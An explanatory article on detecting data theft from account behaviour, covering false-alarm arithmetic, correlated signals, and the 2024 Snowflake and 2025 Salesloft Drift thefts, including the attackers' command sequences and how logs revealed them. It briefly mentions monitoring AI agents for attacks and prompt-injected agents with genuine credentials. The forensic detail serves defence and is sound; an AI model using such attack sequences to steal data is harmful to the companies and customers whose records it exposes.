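Axelsson concluded that most people would lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. He found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he relied on research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. Later work suggests that false alarms also impair judgement. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), participants judged simulated alerts, 32% of which were real. Those who had trained on alerts that were 52% real caught more attacks, and mistook fewer false alarms for attacks, than those who had trained on alerts that were 12% real.

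Ten records per intrusion is a reasonable figure for a quick attack over a network, but Axelsson acknowledged that someone using a stolen identity might leave many more. If his two intruders left 2,000 records each, the base rate would be 0.4%, and even the detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would reach a precision of 80%. Most of this improvement is illusory, because the 4,000 true alerts would concern two people, while the 996 false ones might concern everybody in the office. Analysts investigate people and accounts, so it makes more sense to count those than records.

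### Ten thousand accounts and a limit of three deviations

Suppose a company scores each of its 10,000 accounts once a day and raises an alert when an account's z-score exceeds three. Datadog uses this limit in its ready-made rule *Salesforce anomalous amount of queried tables*, which triggers when the number of different tables a user queries is more than three standard deviations above that user's own baseline.

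Suppose a company monitors 10,000 accounts and flags any whose daily activity is more than three standard deviations above the mean. If daily activity followed a normal distribution, 0.135% of legitimate values would exceed that limit, causing an average of 13.5 false alarms a day. If a thief used one account a month and always exceeded the limit, the company would get one true alert and about 405 false ones in 30 days, a precision of roughly 0.25%.

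The normal distribution is an optimistic assumption. Without it, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most one value in nine lies three or more standard deviations from the mean in either direction, which allows up to 1,111 flagged accounts a day. Real logs are unlikely to produce that many, but people tend to have many quiet days and a few very busy ones, so the upper tail is often long. The exponential distribution is a simple model of such a tail, and it shows how much the number of alerts depends on the assumed distribution.

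| Limit in standard deviations | False alarms a day, normal | False alarms a day, exponential | Most that Chebyshev allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 | 183 | 1,111 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 67 | 625 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 25 | 400 |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 9 | 278 |

Raising the limit from three to four standard deviations removes nearly all false alarms when the data are normally distributed, but less than two-thirds of them when the data are exponentially distributed. A security team that picks the limit from a table of normal probabilities may therefore get hundreds of times as many alerts as it planned for.

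It is safer to run the detector on past logs and choose the limit that yields as many alerts as the analysts can investigate. Datadog asks analysts to check which tables the user queried, whether they hold sensitive data, how the user has recently signed in and when the queries ran, and to ask the user or a manager whether the work was authorised. If each alert takes 20 minutes, 13.5 alerts a day would take 4.5 hours to investigate, and 183 would take 61 hours.

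A higher limit also reduces recall somewhat, depending on how the thief behaves. Emma Martin's invented afternoon, at 111 deviations, would exceed every limit in the table, but a patient thief could stay below all of them.

### Any one signal, or all three

A company could instead act only when several signals raise an alert together. Suppose volume, timing and query structure each raise an alert on 1% of legitimate account-days and 80% of account-days with misuse. If the signals were independent, a rule that required any one of them would catch 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% of account-days with misuse and flag 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of legitimate ones. A rule that required all three would catch only 0.8³ = 51.2% of account-days with misuse, but it would flag just 0.01³, or one in a million, of legitimate ones. Across 10,000 accounts, the stricter rule would raise one false alarm every 100 days on average.

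This looks like a very good bargain, but multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the signals are independent. In general, for volume V, timing T and shape S,

P(V and T and S) = P(V) × P(T | V) × P(S | V and T)

At the end of a quarter, an accountant reads more rows, works later and opens reports she last used three months ago. Once one of these changes has happened, the other two each have more than a 1% chance of happening. An AI agent given a new job may also change its query volume, timing and structure on the same day.

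To see how large the error is, suppose some ordinary cause disrupts 1% of legitimate account-days, and each signal has a 70% chance of firing on those days and a 0.3% chance on all other legitimate days. Each signal then fires on about 1% of legitimate days overall, as before.

| Rule | False alarms a day, independent signals | False alarms a day, shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| Any one signal | 297 | 186 |
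| All three signals | 0.01 | 34 |

The stricter rule now produces about 3,400 times as many false alarms as expected from multiplying the three signals' false-alarm rates. It is still better than the looser rule, but no longer by much. Counting how often all three signals fire together on legitimate days in the logs would correct the estimate.

The signals also change together during misuse, which compensates a little. A thief may trigger all three at once, so the true recall could be well above 51%. But an insider who works normal hours and queries familiar tables would trigger only the volume signal, and the stricter rule would miss that person.

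Google has used Facade to look for insider threats among its staff since 2018. The system learns which documents, database tables and internal services people in similar positions tend to use, then scores each access by how poorly it fits the person. If several people with similar colleagues open similar resources at about the same time, Facade discards the event, on the theory that they probably share a business reason. It then groups each person's remaining unusual events for an analyst to review as one case. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Facade* that discarding shared events assumes an attacker will find it much harder to take over several accounts than one.

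Kantchelian and colleagues designed Facade for a budget of ten audits a day. They point out that even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 alerts on ten million daily events. In tests with simulated attacks mixed into real activity, Facade identified attackers with a daily false-alarm rate below 0.01% per user. For 100,000 employees, that is at most ten false alarms a day, which fits the budget. The researchers describe the loss of recall from keeping false alarms this low as a necessary trade-off. Precision could still be low, because with ten false alarms a day and one real insider a month, there would be about 300 false alerts for every true one.

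### Hospital staff with valid credentials

Hospitals have long dealt with this problem. Nobody can predict who will treat whom in an emergency, so hospitals give staff access to almost any patient's record and check the log afterwards. The typical misuse is an employee using a valid password to look up a celebrity or a relative.

*Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access to electronic health records* (Boxwala and colleagues, 2011) describes two kinds of statistical model trained on 1,291 record accesses that privacy officers had marked as suspicious or appropriate. When one suspicious and one appropriate access were picked at random, the better model scored the suspicious one higher about 95% of the time. The two models caught 76% and 79% of 58 other accesses that separate investigations had already found inappropriate.

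*Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) continued the work with data from two Boston hospitals, where staff had opened records 34.1 million times in six months of 2009. The researchers had 37 features. Seven described the employee, such as whether they were a physician, and 12 described the patient, such as whether they were a VIP or had visited a clinic within the past week. Nine described the access itself, and another nine described the relationship between employee and patient, such as whether they shared a last name. This information helps a great deal in distinguishing staff who open a record out of curiosity from those who open it to provide care, but hardly any of it is in an ordinary database log.

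Experts had labelled only 1,504 of the 34.1 million accesses, because each case requires a long review and they could manage no more than a few hundred in a review period. About one in eight labelled accesses was a violation, but this is not the base rate in the hospitals, because the experts tended to label conspicuous cases. They had also picked out suspicious employees first and then sampled those employees' accesses, so each employee's labelled accesses were either all violations or all legitimate. A model given the names could have scored perfectly by memorising each employee's label, so Menon and colleagues removed the names.

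Precision depends heavily on the choice of sample. A detector with the 79% recall that Boxwala and colleagues measured and an assumed false-alarm rate of 5% would have a precision of 69% on a sample in which one access in eight is a violation. If the true rate of violations were one in 10,000, its precision would be about 0.16%, and the two hospitals would have received some 1.7 million false alarms in six months. Nobody knows the true rate, and the 58 investigated accesses can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate because all of them were violations.

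### What analysts find in the queue

Axelsson did not expect the problem to ease, because faster computers write more records while intrusions are unlikely to increase as quickly. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists the base rate as one of the main causes of alert fatigue, in which analysts get more alerts than they can properly examine.

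*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, measured the alerts at a working security centre. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), which reviews research on false alarms, gives the totals as 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or between 2 and 13 a day, came from true attacks. Another 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a business reason. These were network alerts, many of them unrelated to any account's baseline, so the figures are only a rough guide to drift detection. They do show how much precision depends on the definition of a true alert, since counting failed attempts raises it from 0.01% to 27%.

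Recent detectors that use language models do better, although laboratory results can overstate how well they work. Uber runs one on its employees' AI agents, and it reads the agents' prompts and reasoning as well as their tool calls. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *ADR* that in a benchmark it raised no alarms on 260 harmless tasks and caught 67% of 42 attacks. In more than ten months of live use, it found hundreds of credentials that had left the company's network by accident. A separate layer that blocks such leaks had a precision of 97.2%, though recognising a credential in text is easier than judging an agent's behaviour.

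The benchmark is too small to predict how many false alarms the detector raises in live use. The detector made no errors in 260 tasks, but with 95% confidence that rules out only false-alarm rates above about 1.1%. The detector processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, so a rate of 1.1% would produce over 100 false alarms daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless tasks without an error.

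*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers graded 1,088 alerts from a Security Copilot detector in live use at 208 organisations, and 80.1% were correct. Many of the false alerts came from harmless administrative work that resembled the progress of an attack. The detector investigates incidents in which other tools have already raised alerts, so the base rate of attacks is far higher than in raw activity, which probably helps explain the high precision. This also means it can't catch an attacker whom all the other tools missed. Customers may not have graded a typical selection of alerts.

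### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

A false alert wastes some of an analyst's time. It can do much more harm to the user if software acts on it without human approval, as many companies discovered in April 2025 when Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, wrongly reported that their employees' credentials had leaked.

*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reproduces Microsoft's explanation for a set of compromised-account alerts. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft found that it had been logging some users' refresh tokens, which let a program stay signed in without asking for the password again. It should have logged only information about the tokens. Microsoft corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution, which "inadvertently generated alerts" that the users' credentials might be compromised. Microsoft said it had no indication that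 anyone had used the tokens without permission.

The alerts then triggered the companies' own defences. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* mentions a user whose error code pointed to a conditional access policy, a company's rule for when Entra should refuse a sign-in. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports that the lockouts also affected people who signed in without passwords, which strongly suggests that the reports of leaked passwords were wrong. Administrators could restore access by resetting a password or marking the user as safe.

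The timing was also confusing. Microsoft dated the alerts to the early morning of Sunday 20 April in Universal Time, but the log of the administrator who wrote the Office 365 for IT Pros account showed the change at 05:01 on Saturday. The service health dashboard, where Microsoft tells administrators about faults, showed no problem with Entra ID, so he had to work out from his own records why the system had blocked him.

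None of these alerts depended on a change in anyone's query volume, timing or shape, but a query-drift alert can trigger the same automatic lockout. The episode also shows that false alarms can arrive all at once. A company that expects an average of 13.5 a day might get none for weeks and then hundreds in a morning, for example after a software upgrade changes everyone's queries. Requiring a person to approve further lockouts once automatic ones pass a certain number per hour would limit the damage, but it would also give more time to a thief who had stolen many credentials.

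### A missed theft against a false lockout

Let *T* be the cost of leaving a thief in an account and *L* the cost of locking out a legitimate user. If a share *p* of alerts is true, locking the account on every alert is worthwhile when *pT* exceeds (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

p > L / (L + T)

*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security alerts, weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, on the grounds that a missed attack leaves the attacker inside while a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time. If a missed theft did nine times as much harm as a false lockout, a company should lock accounts automatically once precision exceeded 10%. The 80.1% precision from Microsoft's customers would justify automatic locking, but Axelsson's 2% would not. If a theft did a thousand times as much harm, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%, and even the company with 405 false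 alarms for each true one should lock every account that triggered an alert.

That conclusion is hard to accept, partly because *L* varies so much. An accountant who is locked out may lose a morning's work, but locking out an agent that a whole department uses can stop everyone's work. In a hospital, a lockout can be dangerous. In Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, Daniel Fabbri, an expert on auditing medical records, gives the example of a physician who can't open a patient's record in an emergency and orders a drug to which the patient is allergic. Hospitals therefore often prefer quick detection to blocking. Fabbri adds that checking accesses as they happen can raise more false alarms, because the information that explains an access may not enter the record until afterwards. Waiting for that information improves precision but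 gives a thief time to copy a database.

Milder responses reduce *L*. The system could ask the user to sign in again, or cap the number of rows an account can export until somebody has reviewed the alert. A new sign-in would stop a thief who has only a stolen session, but not an insider, who knows the password, or a prompt-injected agent, whose credentials are genuine. A cap on rows limits all three, and a legitimate user who triggers it by mistake can still keep working.

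## Stolen passwords at Snowflake's customers, 2024

In the spring of 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to sign in to the Snowflake databases of many large companies and copy the data. On 10 June 2024, Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, published a report on the group, which it calls UNC5537. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* summarises the findings. The thefts began on 14 April. The passwords came from infostealers, malicious programs that collect credentials from infected computers, and Mandiant found no evidence of a breach at Snowflake itself. The group tried to extort money from many of the victims and offered their data for sale on criminal forums.

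Mandiant and Snowflake warned at least 165 customers that thieves might have taken their data, according to SANS NewsBites' *Snowflake Customer Database Data Theft Due to Compromised Customer Credentials* (2024). The number of actual intrusions is less certain. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant told Cybersecurity Dive that the group had accessed the databases of over 100 customers.

### From listing tables to downloading them

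UNC5537 used largely the same commands across customers. CyberMaterial's *UNC5537* lists these commands, and the table adds the signals that each could change. In Snowflake, a stage is a storage area for files moving into or out of the database.

| Command | What it does | Signal it could change | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOW TABLES | Lists the tables | Shape | A new analyst looks around |
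| SELECT * FROM | Reads every column and row of a table | Shape, volume | An engineer checks or copies a table |
| CREATE TEMPORARY STAGE | Sets up a storage area that disappears when the session ends | Shape | A program moves data between systems |
| COPY INTO | Writes the data to files in the stage | Shape, volume | A nightly backup |
| GET | Downloads the files | Shape, volume | An engineer fetches an export |

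SHOW TABLES returns only table names, so an alert on that unfamiliar command could arrive before the thief has any customer data.

Mandiant (2024) followed its report with a threat-hunting guide, a collection of searches that customers could run on up to a year of their own logs. The guide describes another early sign, a large number of SHOW GRANT commands, which preceded the theft in several cases. These commands list an account's permissions, and the thieves used them to check that the account could read a table before they queried it. This probably spared them some failed queries, so a detector that relied on refusals might have had few to flag.

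Any of these steps could also come at an unusual hour or unusually soon after the previous one. But timing is the least documented of the three signals, and Mandiant's guide doesn't list the hours when the thieves tended to work. It does suggest looking for queries that run longer than average, as a query that copies a large table might well do.

The thieves also compressed the files before downloading them. Compression reduces the number of bytes but not the number of rows, so row counts are the better measure of how much they took. Mandiant also recommends row counts over the computing power a query uses, because legitimate queries can use a lot. It warns against relying on Snowflake's figures for bytes sent over the network, which turned out to be inaccurate.

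### What the searches could find

Mandiant noticed a distinctive spike in the number of different tables and views (saved queries that behave like tables) that the affected accounts read. It advises dividing each day's count by the account's own average, because a busy service account (one used by a program) can otherwise hide a thief's activity. Suppose a service account goes from its average of 400 tables a day to 440, and an analyst's account goes from its average of 2 to 30. The service account has the larger increase, 40 tables against 28, but it has reached only 110% of its average, while the analyst's account has reached 1,500%.

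A drop in the failure rate can also be suspicious. If a badly configured program fails on half of its 100 daily queries, and a thief using its account adds 100 successful ones, the failure rate drops from 50% to 25%. Mandiant suggests that such an unexplained drop may mean a person is using a program's account. It could equally mean that somebody has started to repair the program.

Other searches were based on the client program, the software that connects to the database. In one investigation, Mandiant saw the thieves explore with DBeaver, a common database tool, then run more precise queries from a Java program, and then take most of the data with SnowSQL, Snowflake's own command-line tool. DBeaver and SnowSQL are ordinary software, and Mandiant found that uncompromised accounts had used SnowSQL in early 2023. Mandiant therefore treats the program's name as evidence to combine with other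 findings.

*Investigating UNC5537*, by Klayman and Yosef of the security company Hunters, includes a search for rare programs. The search lists programs that nobody at the customer company used between December 2023 and February 2024 and that appear in fewer than 50 sessions from March onwards. This works well for an unusual tool such as the thieves' own "rapeflake". It would miss SnowSQL at any company where even one engineer had used it that winter, because the baseline covers the whole company. A baseline for each account would catch that case, but it would also raise an alert whenever an employee tried a new tool.

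Network addresses are even weaker evidence. UNC5537 mostly connected through Mullvad and Private Internet Access, two commercial VPN services, which hide a user's own address. An address new to an account is worth checking, but employees also travel and use VPNs. After the thefts became known, customers could search for the addresses that Snowflake had published. Datadog Security Labs warns that such searches are prone to false alarms because providers reassign addresses, and suggests checking for other activity from the address.

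A simpler test, which suits the export commands, is to check whether an account is using a command for the first time. An account that has only ever sent SELECT queries has no obvious reason to create a stage and download files from it. Mitiga (2024), a cloud security company, found that an account's first access to a new resource was a particularly good lead. Mandiant also points out that Snowflake keeps a list of stages, including deleted ones. The query Mandiant published for searching that list returns only stages with an external web address, so it would miss a temporary stage inside Snowflake, which GET can download from. The query log would still contain the CREATE STAGE command.

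### A baseline that includes the theft

Klayman and Yosef also published a volume check. It totals the bytes returned to each user on each of the past 30 days, and flags any day whose total exceeds 1 megabyte and is more than three standard deviations above that user's mean. This is Denning's test, but the mean and standard deviation include the day being tested, so a large theft raises the threshold it has to exceed.

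If a user was active on *n* days and one of them was a theft, the highest z-score that day can reach, however much the thief took, is

z = (n − 1) / √n

With ten active days, the maximum score is 2.85, so the check cannot flag the theft. It needs at least 11 active days, and therefore misses theft from an account that runs one report a week or that its owner has nearly abandoned.

Spreading the theft over several days hides it further. If the thief takes equal amounts on *k* of the *n* days, and the user's other days are all alike, each day of theft scores

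z = √((n − k)(n − 1) / (nk))

For an office worker with 22 active days, one day of theft scores 4.5, two days score 3.1 each, and three days score 2.5 each. Ordinary variation between the other days lowers these figures. Theft over three days is realistic, since Mandiant saw thieves run several thousand identical queries across three separate days. Taking the mean and standard deviation from an earlier period, as Klayman and Yosef do for client programs, would solve the problem by keeping the theft days out of both.

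The check also undercounts data stolen with COPY INTO, because it measures the bytes in query results, and COPY INTO writes the data to files and returns little more than a summary. Snowflake records the number of rows unloaded in a separate column, which Mandiant includes in its searches. A volume check for this kind of theft should use that column.

### Backups, pipelines and migrations

Data engineers also use all the commands in the table, so the commands alone don't distinguish a theft from legitimate work. An engineer moving a company's records to another database may list the tables, select everything, create a stage, copy the data into it and download the files, in that order and in one afternoon.

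Scheduled jobs are easier to deal with because they repeat. Mandiant had to filter out backups and traffic from Kafka and Spark, two systems for moving and processing data. In its search for long-running queries, excluding the two client programs that produced the most results cut the list from 60,000 to around 500. That is short enough to read, but one of the excluded programs was Snowflake's Python connector, so the queries of a thief who used the same connector would be excluded too. It would be safer to exclude only known combinations of account, program, address and hour.

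A regular backup job's baseline already includes export commands. If a thief steals the backup account's password, the change is more likely to show in the client program, IP address or time of day than in the structure of the queries. A one-off migration has no history to compare with, so an analyst would have to ask the engineer or find the approved request for the work.

Klayman and Yosef list questions for analysts to ask in such cases, including whether the user is normally active at that time of day, whether the user or anyone else at the company normally uses the program, and whether the address has appeared before. An engineer with a new laptop might use a new program from a new address, but would have less reason to also read 30 unfamiliar tables.

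### How the victims found out

The first warning came from the stolen data rather than the queries that collected it. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that Mandiant's first lead in April was intelligence about stolen database records, which it later traced to one customer's Snowflake database. According to Candid.Technology's *UNC5537 targets Snowflake customer databases in extensive data theft*, that customer brought in investigators only after receiving an alert about the theft.

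AT&T lost call and text records covering nearly all of its customers. According to its regulatory filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), the records were copied between 14 and 25 April. AT&T learned of the theft on 19 April, when a thief claimed to have the call logs, but the copying continued for six more days.

Those six days complicate the case for faster alerts, because a warning helps only if someone can act on it. The thief's claim may not have identified the account or even the system involved. An alert from the query log would have shown the account, the tables and the client program, which might have let AT&T close the account sooner.

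It is less clear how Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, discovered its breach. The Record's *Live Nation confirms Ticketmaster breach after hackers hawk stolen info* reports that the company found "unauthorized activity" in a cloud database on 20 May, a week before criminals put the data on sale. The company could have learned of it from a behavioural alert, an outside tip or an employee who noticed something. Snowflake says it became aware of the campaign on 23 May, 39 days after the thefts began, and it disclosed the campaign a week later.

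In a July letter (U.S. Senate, 2024), senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked AT&T for a detailed timeline, including how it discovered the breach. No public reply is known. There is also no clear public account of the first warning at most of the other organisations. A behavioural alert may therefore have come first somewhere, but none of the cases described here documents one. This doesn't show that the checks would have failed, since it is also unclear how many customers were running them in April.

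Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) gives a wider picture, drawn from the firm's investigations of all kinds of attack in 2024.

| First source of the warning | Share of cases | Median days before detection |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 43% | 10 |
| An outside body, such as the police or a security company | 43% | 26 |
| The attacker | 14% | 5 |

Victims learn of a breach soonest when the attacker tells them, because most attackers who do so want a ransom. The 43% of breaches that victims found themselves is an upper limit for behavioural alerts, because it also includes alerts from other security tools and suspicious activity that employees reported. The figures cover only cases in which the victim needed Mandiant's help, so they may leave out companies that caught a thief in the first hour and closed the account.

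### A second factor at login

The affected accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone. They also lacked network allow-lists, which refuse connections from unapproved addresses. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that only a username and password protected AT&T's records. Credentials for about 80% of the accounts had already leaked, and some of the infostealer infections dated back to 2020.

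For people's accounts, prevention was clearly a better option than behavioural checks. A second factor would have stopped thieves who had only a password before they ran their first SHOW TABLES. An allow-list would have blocked the VPN addresses, and even replacing old passwords would have made many of the stolen ones useless. Behavioural checks would have needed a warm-up period and a choice of limit. They would also have had to distinguish thieves from engineers who use the same commands, and someone would then have had to respond in time.

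Stronger login does not stop insiders, though. A backup program that runs unattended can't type in a code, so its account needs other protection, such as a cryptographic key and a fixed list of allowed addresses. A second factor for people also doesn't help when a thief steals a program's access token, as happened in the Drift thefts of August 2025. Behavioural monitoring is most useful in these cases.

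In June 2024, Snowflake was still developing a plan to require stronger controls. That October, it made multi-factor authentication the default for people in newly created Snowflake accounts. In December, it announced that it would stop accepting passwords alone, with a target date of November 2025, and introduced a service that disables passwords found in leaked collections. Its Trust Center lets customers check their accounts for security risks. Some older accounts may still accept passwords alone, but customers can check this in Snowflake's login history, which records the second factor, if any, used for each sign-in.

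## A chatbot's stolen access token: the Drift thefts of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its maker, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to other software, including the Salesforce databases that hold their sales and support records. A customer approves the connection once, under the OAuth standard, and Drift receives an access token. From then on, the token lets Drift access that customer's Salesforce data without a password or a code from a phone.

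In August 2025, a thief used these tokens to copy data from Salesforce customers. According to TechTarget's *News brief Salesloft Drift breach update and timeline*, the thief had broken into Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub months earlier and later taken the tokens from Drift's cloud systems. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), dates the copying from 8 August to at least 18 August. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) cites Google's count of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

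The thief's own programs sent requests straight to Salesforce under Drift's identity, without manipulating the chatbot, so a record of Drift's conversations would have contained no sign of the theft. The evidence was in Salesforce's logs, mixed with any requests the real Drift was making at the time.

### Cloudflare's log, second by second

Cloudflare (2025), which runs a network that protects and speeds up websites, published an unusually detailed record of the thief's requests. Cloudflare kept its support cases in Salesforce and used Drift to let visitors to its website contact the company. The table lists the main requests, with times in Universal Time, and the signals that each could have changed. An object in Salesforce is roughly a database table.

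| Time | Request | Signal it could change |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14:09 | List all objects | Shape |
| 13 August, 19:33:07 | Read the structure of Case records | Shape |
| 13 August, 19:33:11 | Run a broad query on Case records | Shape, volume |
| 14 August, 00:17:47 to 00:18:00 | Count accounts, contacts and users | Shape |
| 14 August, 04:34:39 | Read up to 5,000 rows on the history of case teams | Shape, volume |
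| 14 August, 11:09:21 | Read details of 20 recently active users | Shape |
| 14 August, 11:09:22 | Read the service's usage limits | Shape |
| Until 16 August, 19:26 | Nothing | None |
| 16 August, 19:28:08 | Count the cases | Shape |
| 17 August, 11:11:55 | Count the cases again, from a new address | Shape |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Export the cases in bulk | Shape, volume |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | Delete the export job | Shape |

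Evidence of unusual query structure was available from the first listing, about four and a half days before the export began. The export lasted 3 minutes and 22 seconds.

The attacker took some data before the bulk export, though. Cloudflare dates the theft of case data from 19:33 on 13 August, only 21 hours after the listing, when the broad query returned one of the larger early responses. Listing the objects and reading the structure of Case are metadata requests, not queries, so a detector that reads only the query log would have had its first evidence just as the attacker took the first customer data. That would still have been about 88 hours before the bulk export.

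Volume was a poor early signal. A query such as `SELECT COUNT() FROM Case` returns a single number however many cases there are, so a check on the number of rows returned would miss it. The broad query and the request for up to 5,000 rows might have exceeded a row limit, depending on how much Drift normally read.

The thief's pauses would have been hard to see in the account's log. Cloudflare puts the long pause at nearly 48 hours, although the time stamps on either side of it are 56 hours apart. If the real Drift kept working throughout, the account was never silent, and an analyst would have found the pause only by separating the requests by network address.

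A chatbot answers visitors at any hour, so the time of the export, 4:11 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where Cloudflare has its headquarters, is not much help either. The one-second gap between the last count and the start of the export points to a script, which does little to distinguish the thief from Drift because Drift is also a program.

### Was any of this new for Drift?

Drift's normal queries at Cloudflare are not public, so we can only infer that a particular request was new, with more confidence for some requests than for others. A chatbot that passes visitors' questions to the support team may well create cases, and it may read the structure of Case to determine which fields to fill in. It may also look up employees to find an available salesperson. But it has no obvious need to count all of the company's contacts or export the text of every support case.

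The order of the requests is probably better evidence than any single request. The thief listed the objects, examined the most interesting one, measured the tables, checked the limits and then exported the data. A newly installed integration may do much the same on its first day, because it has to look up how the customer has set up Salesforce and make an initial copy. The sequence is therefore stronger evidence in an account that has been running for months.

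Larsen and colleagues at Google found a similar pattern at other victims. They list a set of counting queries and a query for user details. The user query has the same 20 columns, in the same order, as the one in Cloudflare's log, except that Cloudflare's has a placeholder where Google's has the value "true". The query therefore seems distinctive enough to help identify the attack. Any other customer could search its own logs for it, but Google did not publish it until 26 August, after the thefts.

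### What an alert can do after six hours

Salesforce can take hours to compute some anomaly events, including the one for unusual use of its programming interfaces. Suppose the delay is six hours and each of the requests below would have been unusual enough to trigger an alert.

| Trigger | Alert arrives | What the company could still protect |
|---|---|---|
| Listing of objects, 12 August, 22:14 | 13 August, 04:14 | All the case data |
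| Broad query on cases, 13 August, 19:33 | 14 August, 01:33 | Whatever that query did not return |
| Count of cases, 16 August, 19:28 | 17 August, 01:28 | The bulk of the cases, if somebody acted within ten hours |
| Bulk export, 17 August, 11:11 | 17 August, 17:11 | Only the credentials and people mentioned in the cases |

More generally, if the trigger comes at time *t*, the alert takes *d* to arrive, a person takes *r* to respond and the export starts at time *e*, the response prevents the export only when

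t + d + r < e

If the listing had triggered the alert, *d* + *r* could have been as long as 109 hours, but interrupting the export after it had started would have required *d* + *r* to be less than 202 seconds. A slow detector could therefore have been fast enough if it flagged the listing, but far too slow if it flagged only the export.

An alert after the export is still useful, because the thief mainly wanted the credentials that customers had pasted into the cases, and a company can prevent the next theft by replacing those credentials before anyone uses them. Larsen and colleagues found that the thief searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon access keys and Snowflake tokens. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the data, replaced them all and has seen no suspicious use of them. An alert six hours after the export would have let Cloudflare start replacing them almost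 six days sooner.

Earlier detection could also have protected other customers. The thief was still active at another company on 18 August, a day after exporting Cloudflare's data. Only Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke every customer's tokens at once, and they did so on 20 August. If a customer had recognised and reported the misuse on 13 August, many of the others might have been spared, provided that Salesloft believed the report and acted quickly.

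Deleting the export job removed the main piece of evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the export from the remaining logs.

### Who noticed, and when

Cloudflare learned of the theft only when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, six days after the export. The two companies had revoked the tokens three days earlier, and Salesloft had posted a notice on its website, but Cloudflare had no indication that its own data was involved. JFrog, a software company, also heard from Salesforce on 23 August, according to a list of victims compiled by the security company UpGuard.

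Salesloft said in a notice on 20 August that it had detected a "security issue" in Drift, according to the news site Salesforce Ben. Anomali's *Salesloft Drift breach recap* dates the detection to 19 August, 11 days after the thefts began. It is unclear what first made Salesloft suspicious, so the detection can't be counted as a success for behavioural monitoring.

The best evidence of an alert during the thefts comes from Darktrace, a company whose software learns how each customer's accounts normally behave. Foulger, who works there, describes two customers in the United States. On 17 August, the software detected a sign-in through Drift from a rare address while the same user was active somewhere else. The thief used the same address for Cloudflare's export. A long run of requests followed the sign-in, including a probable bulk export and a deletion.

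At the other customer, on 18 August, less than a minute passed between the sign-in and the deletion of the export job. Darktrace's software suggested disabling the account, but the customer had configured it to require a person's confirmation. Even immediate confirmation would probably have been too late, because the deletion was among the events that prompted the suggestion, and a thief has little reason to delete an export job before collecting the data. A rule that disabled the account at sign-in would have acted sooner, but it could also have cut off the real Drift whenever Salesloft moved it to new servers.

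Foulger does not report whether either customer acted on the alerts or learned of the theft from them. The company that sells the detector chose both cases, so they can't show how often the detector missed the thief elsewhere.

Researchers at Mitiga, the security company that investigated the Snowflake thefts, had the more basic problem of not knowing what Drift was. Mitiga's *ShinyHunters and UNC6395 inside the Salesforce and Salesloft breaches* describes how, before the thefts became public, they saw traffic from Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, reach Salesforce through the Drift app. They first had to find out what the app did and whether such traffic was normal for it. They could have learned most of this quickly from an up-to-date list of integrations with an owner and a purpose for each.

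### Fixed rules for a narrow identity

Okta, which sells sign-in software, also used Drift, and the thief tried its token too. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the attempts failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved IP addresses. This rule was the clearest success of the episode, and it required no baseline of normal activity. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) adds that Salesloft had declared Drift's address ranges in advance, so other customers could have set the same rule.

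Okta discovered the refused attempts only when it checked its logs after hearing about the thefts. The rule had protected its data, but Okta had received no alert that a thief held a valid token. A refusal of this kind should trigger an immediate alert, because the most likely innocent explanation, that the vendor has changed its servers, can be checked with one message to the vendor.

The rule has to list exact addresses, not just network providers. At Cloudflare, the thief first connected from an address at Amazon's cloud service, where Drift's own systems ran. A detector that looks only for unfamiliar providers might not have flagged the thief until 17 August, when the thief switched to the hosting company DigitalOcean. The export started 33 seconds after the thief signed in from there.

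Rules about addresses also fail if the thief works from inside the vendor's systems, because the requests then come from an allowed address. A customer can still limit which objects the integration may read. This would have stopped the thief from counting accounts and contacts if Drift didn't need to read them. It would not have protected the cases if Drift needed to read those, and the thief exported only cases from Cloudflare.

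A cap on exports would have helped more. If an integration can read at most *c* records an hour, and the company needs *d* + *r* hours to detect and stop a theft, then

loss ≤ c × (d + r)

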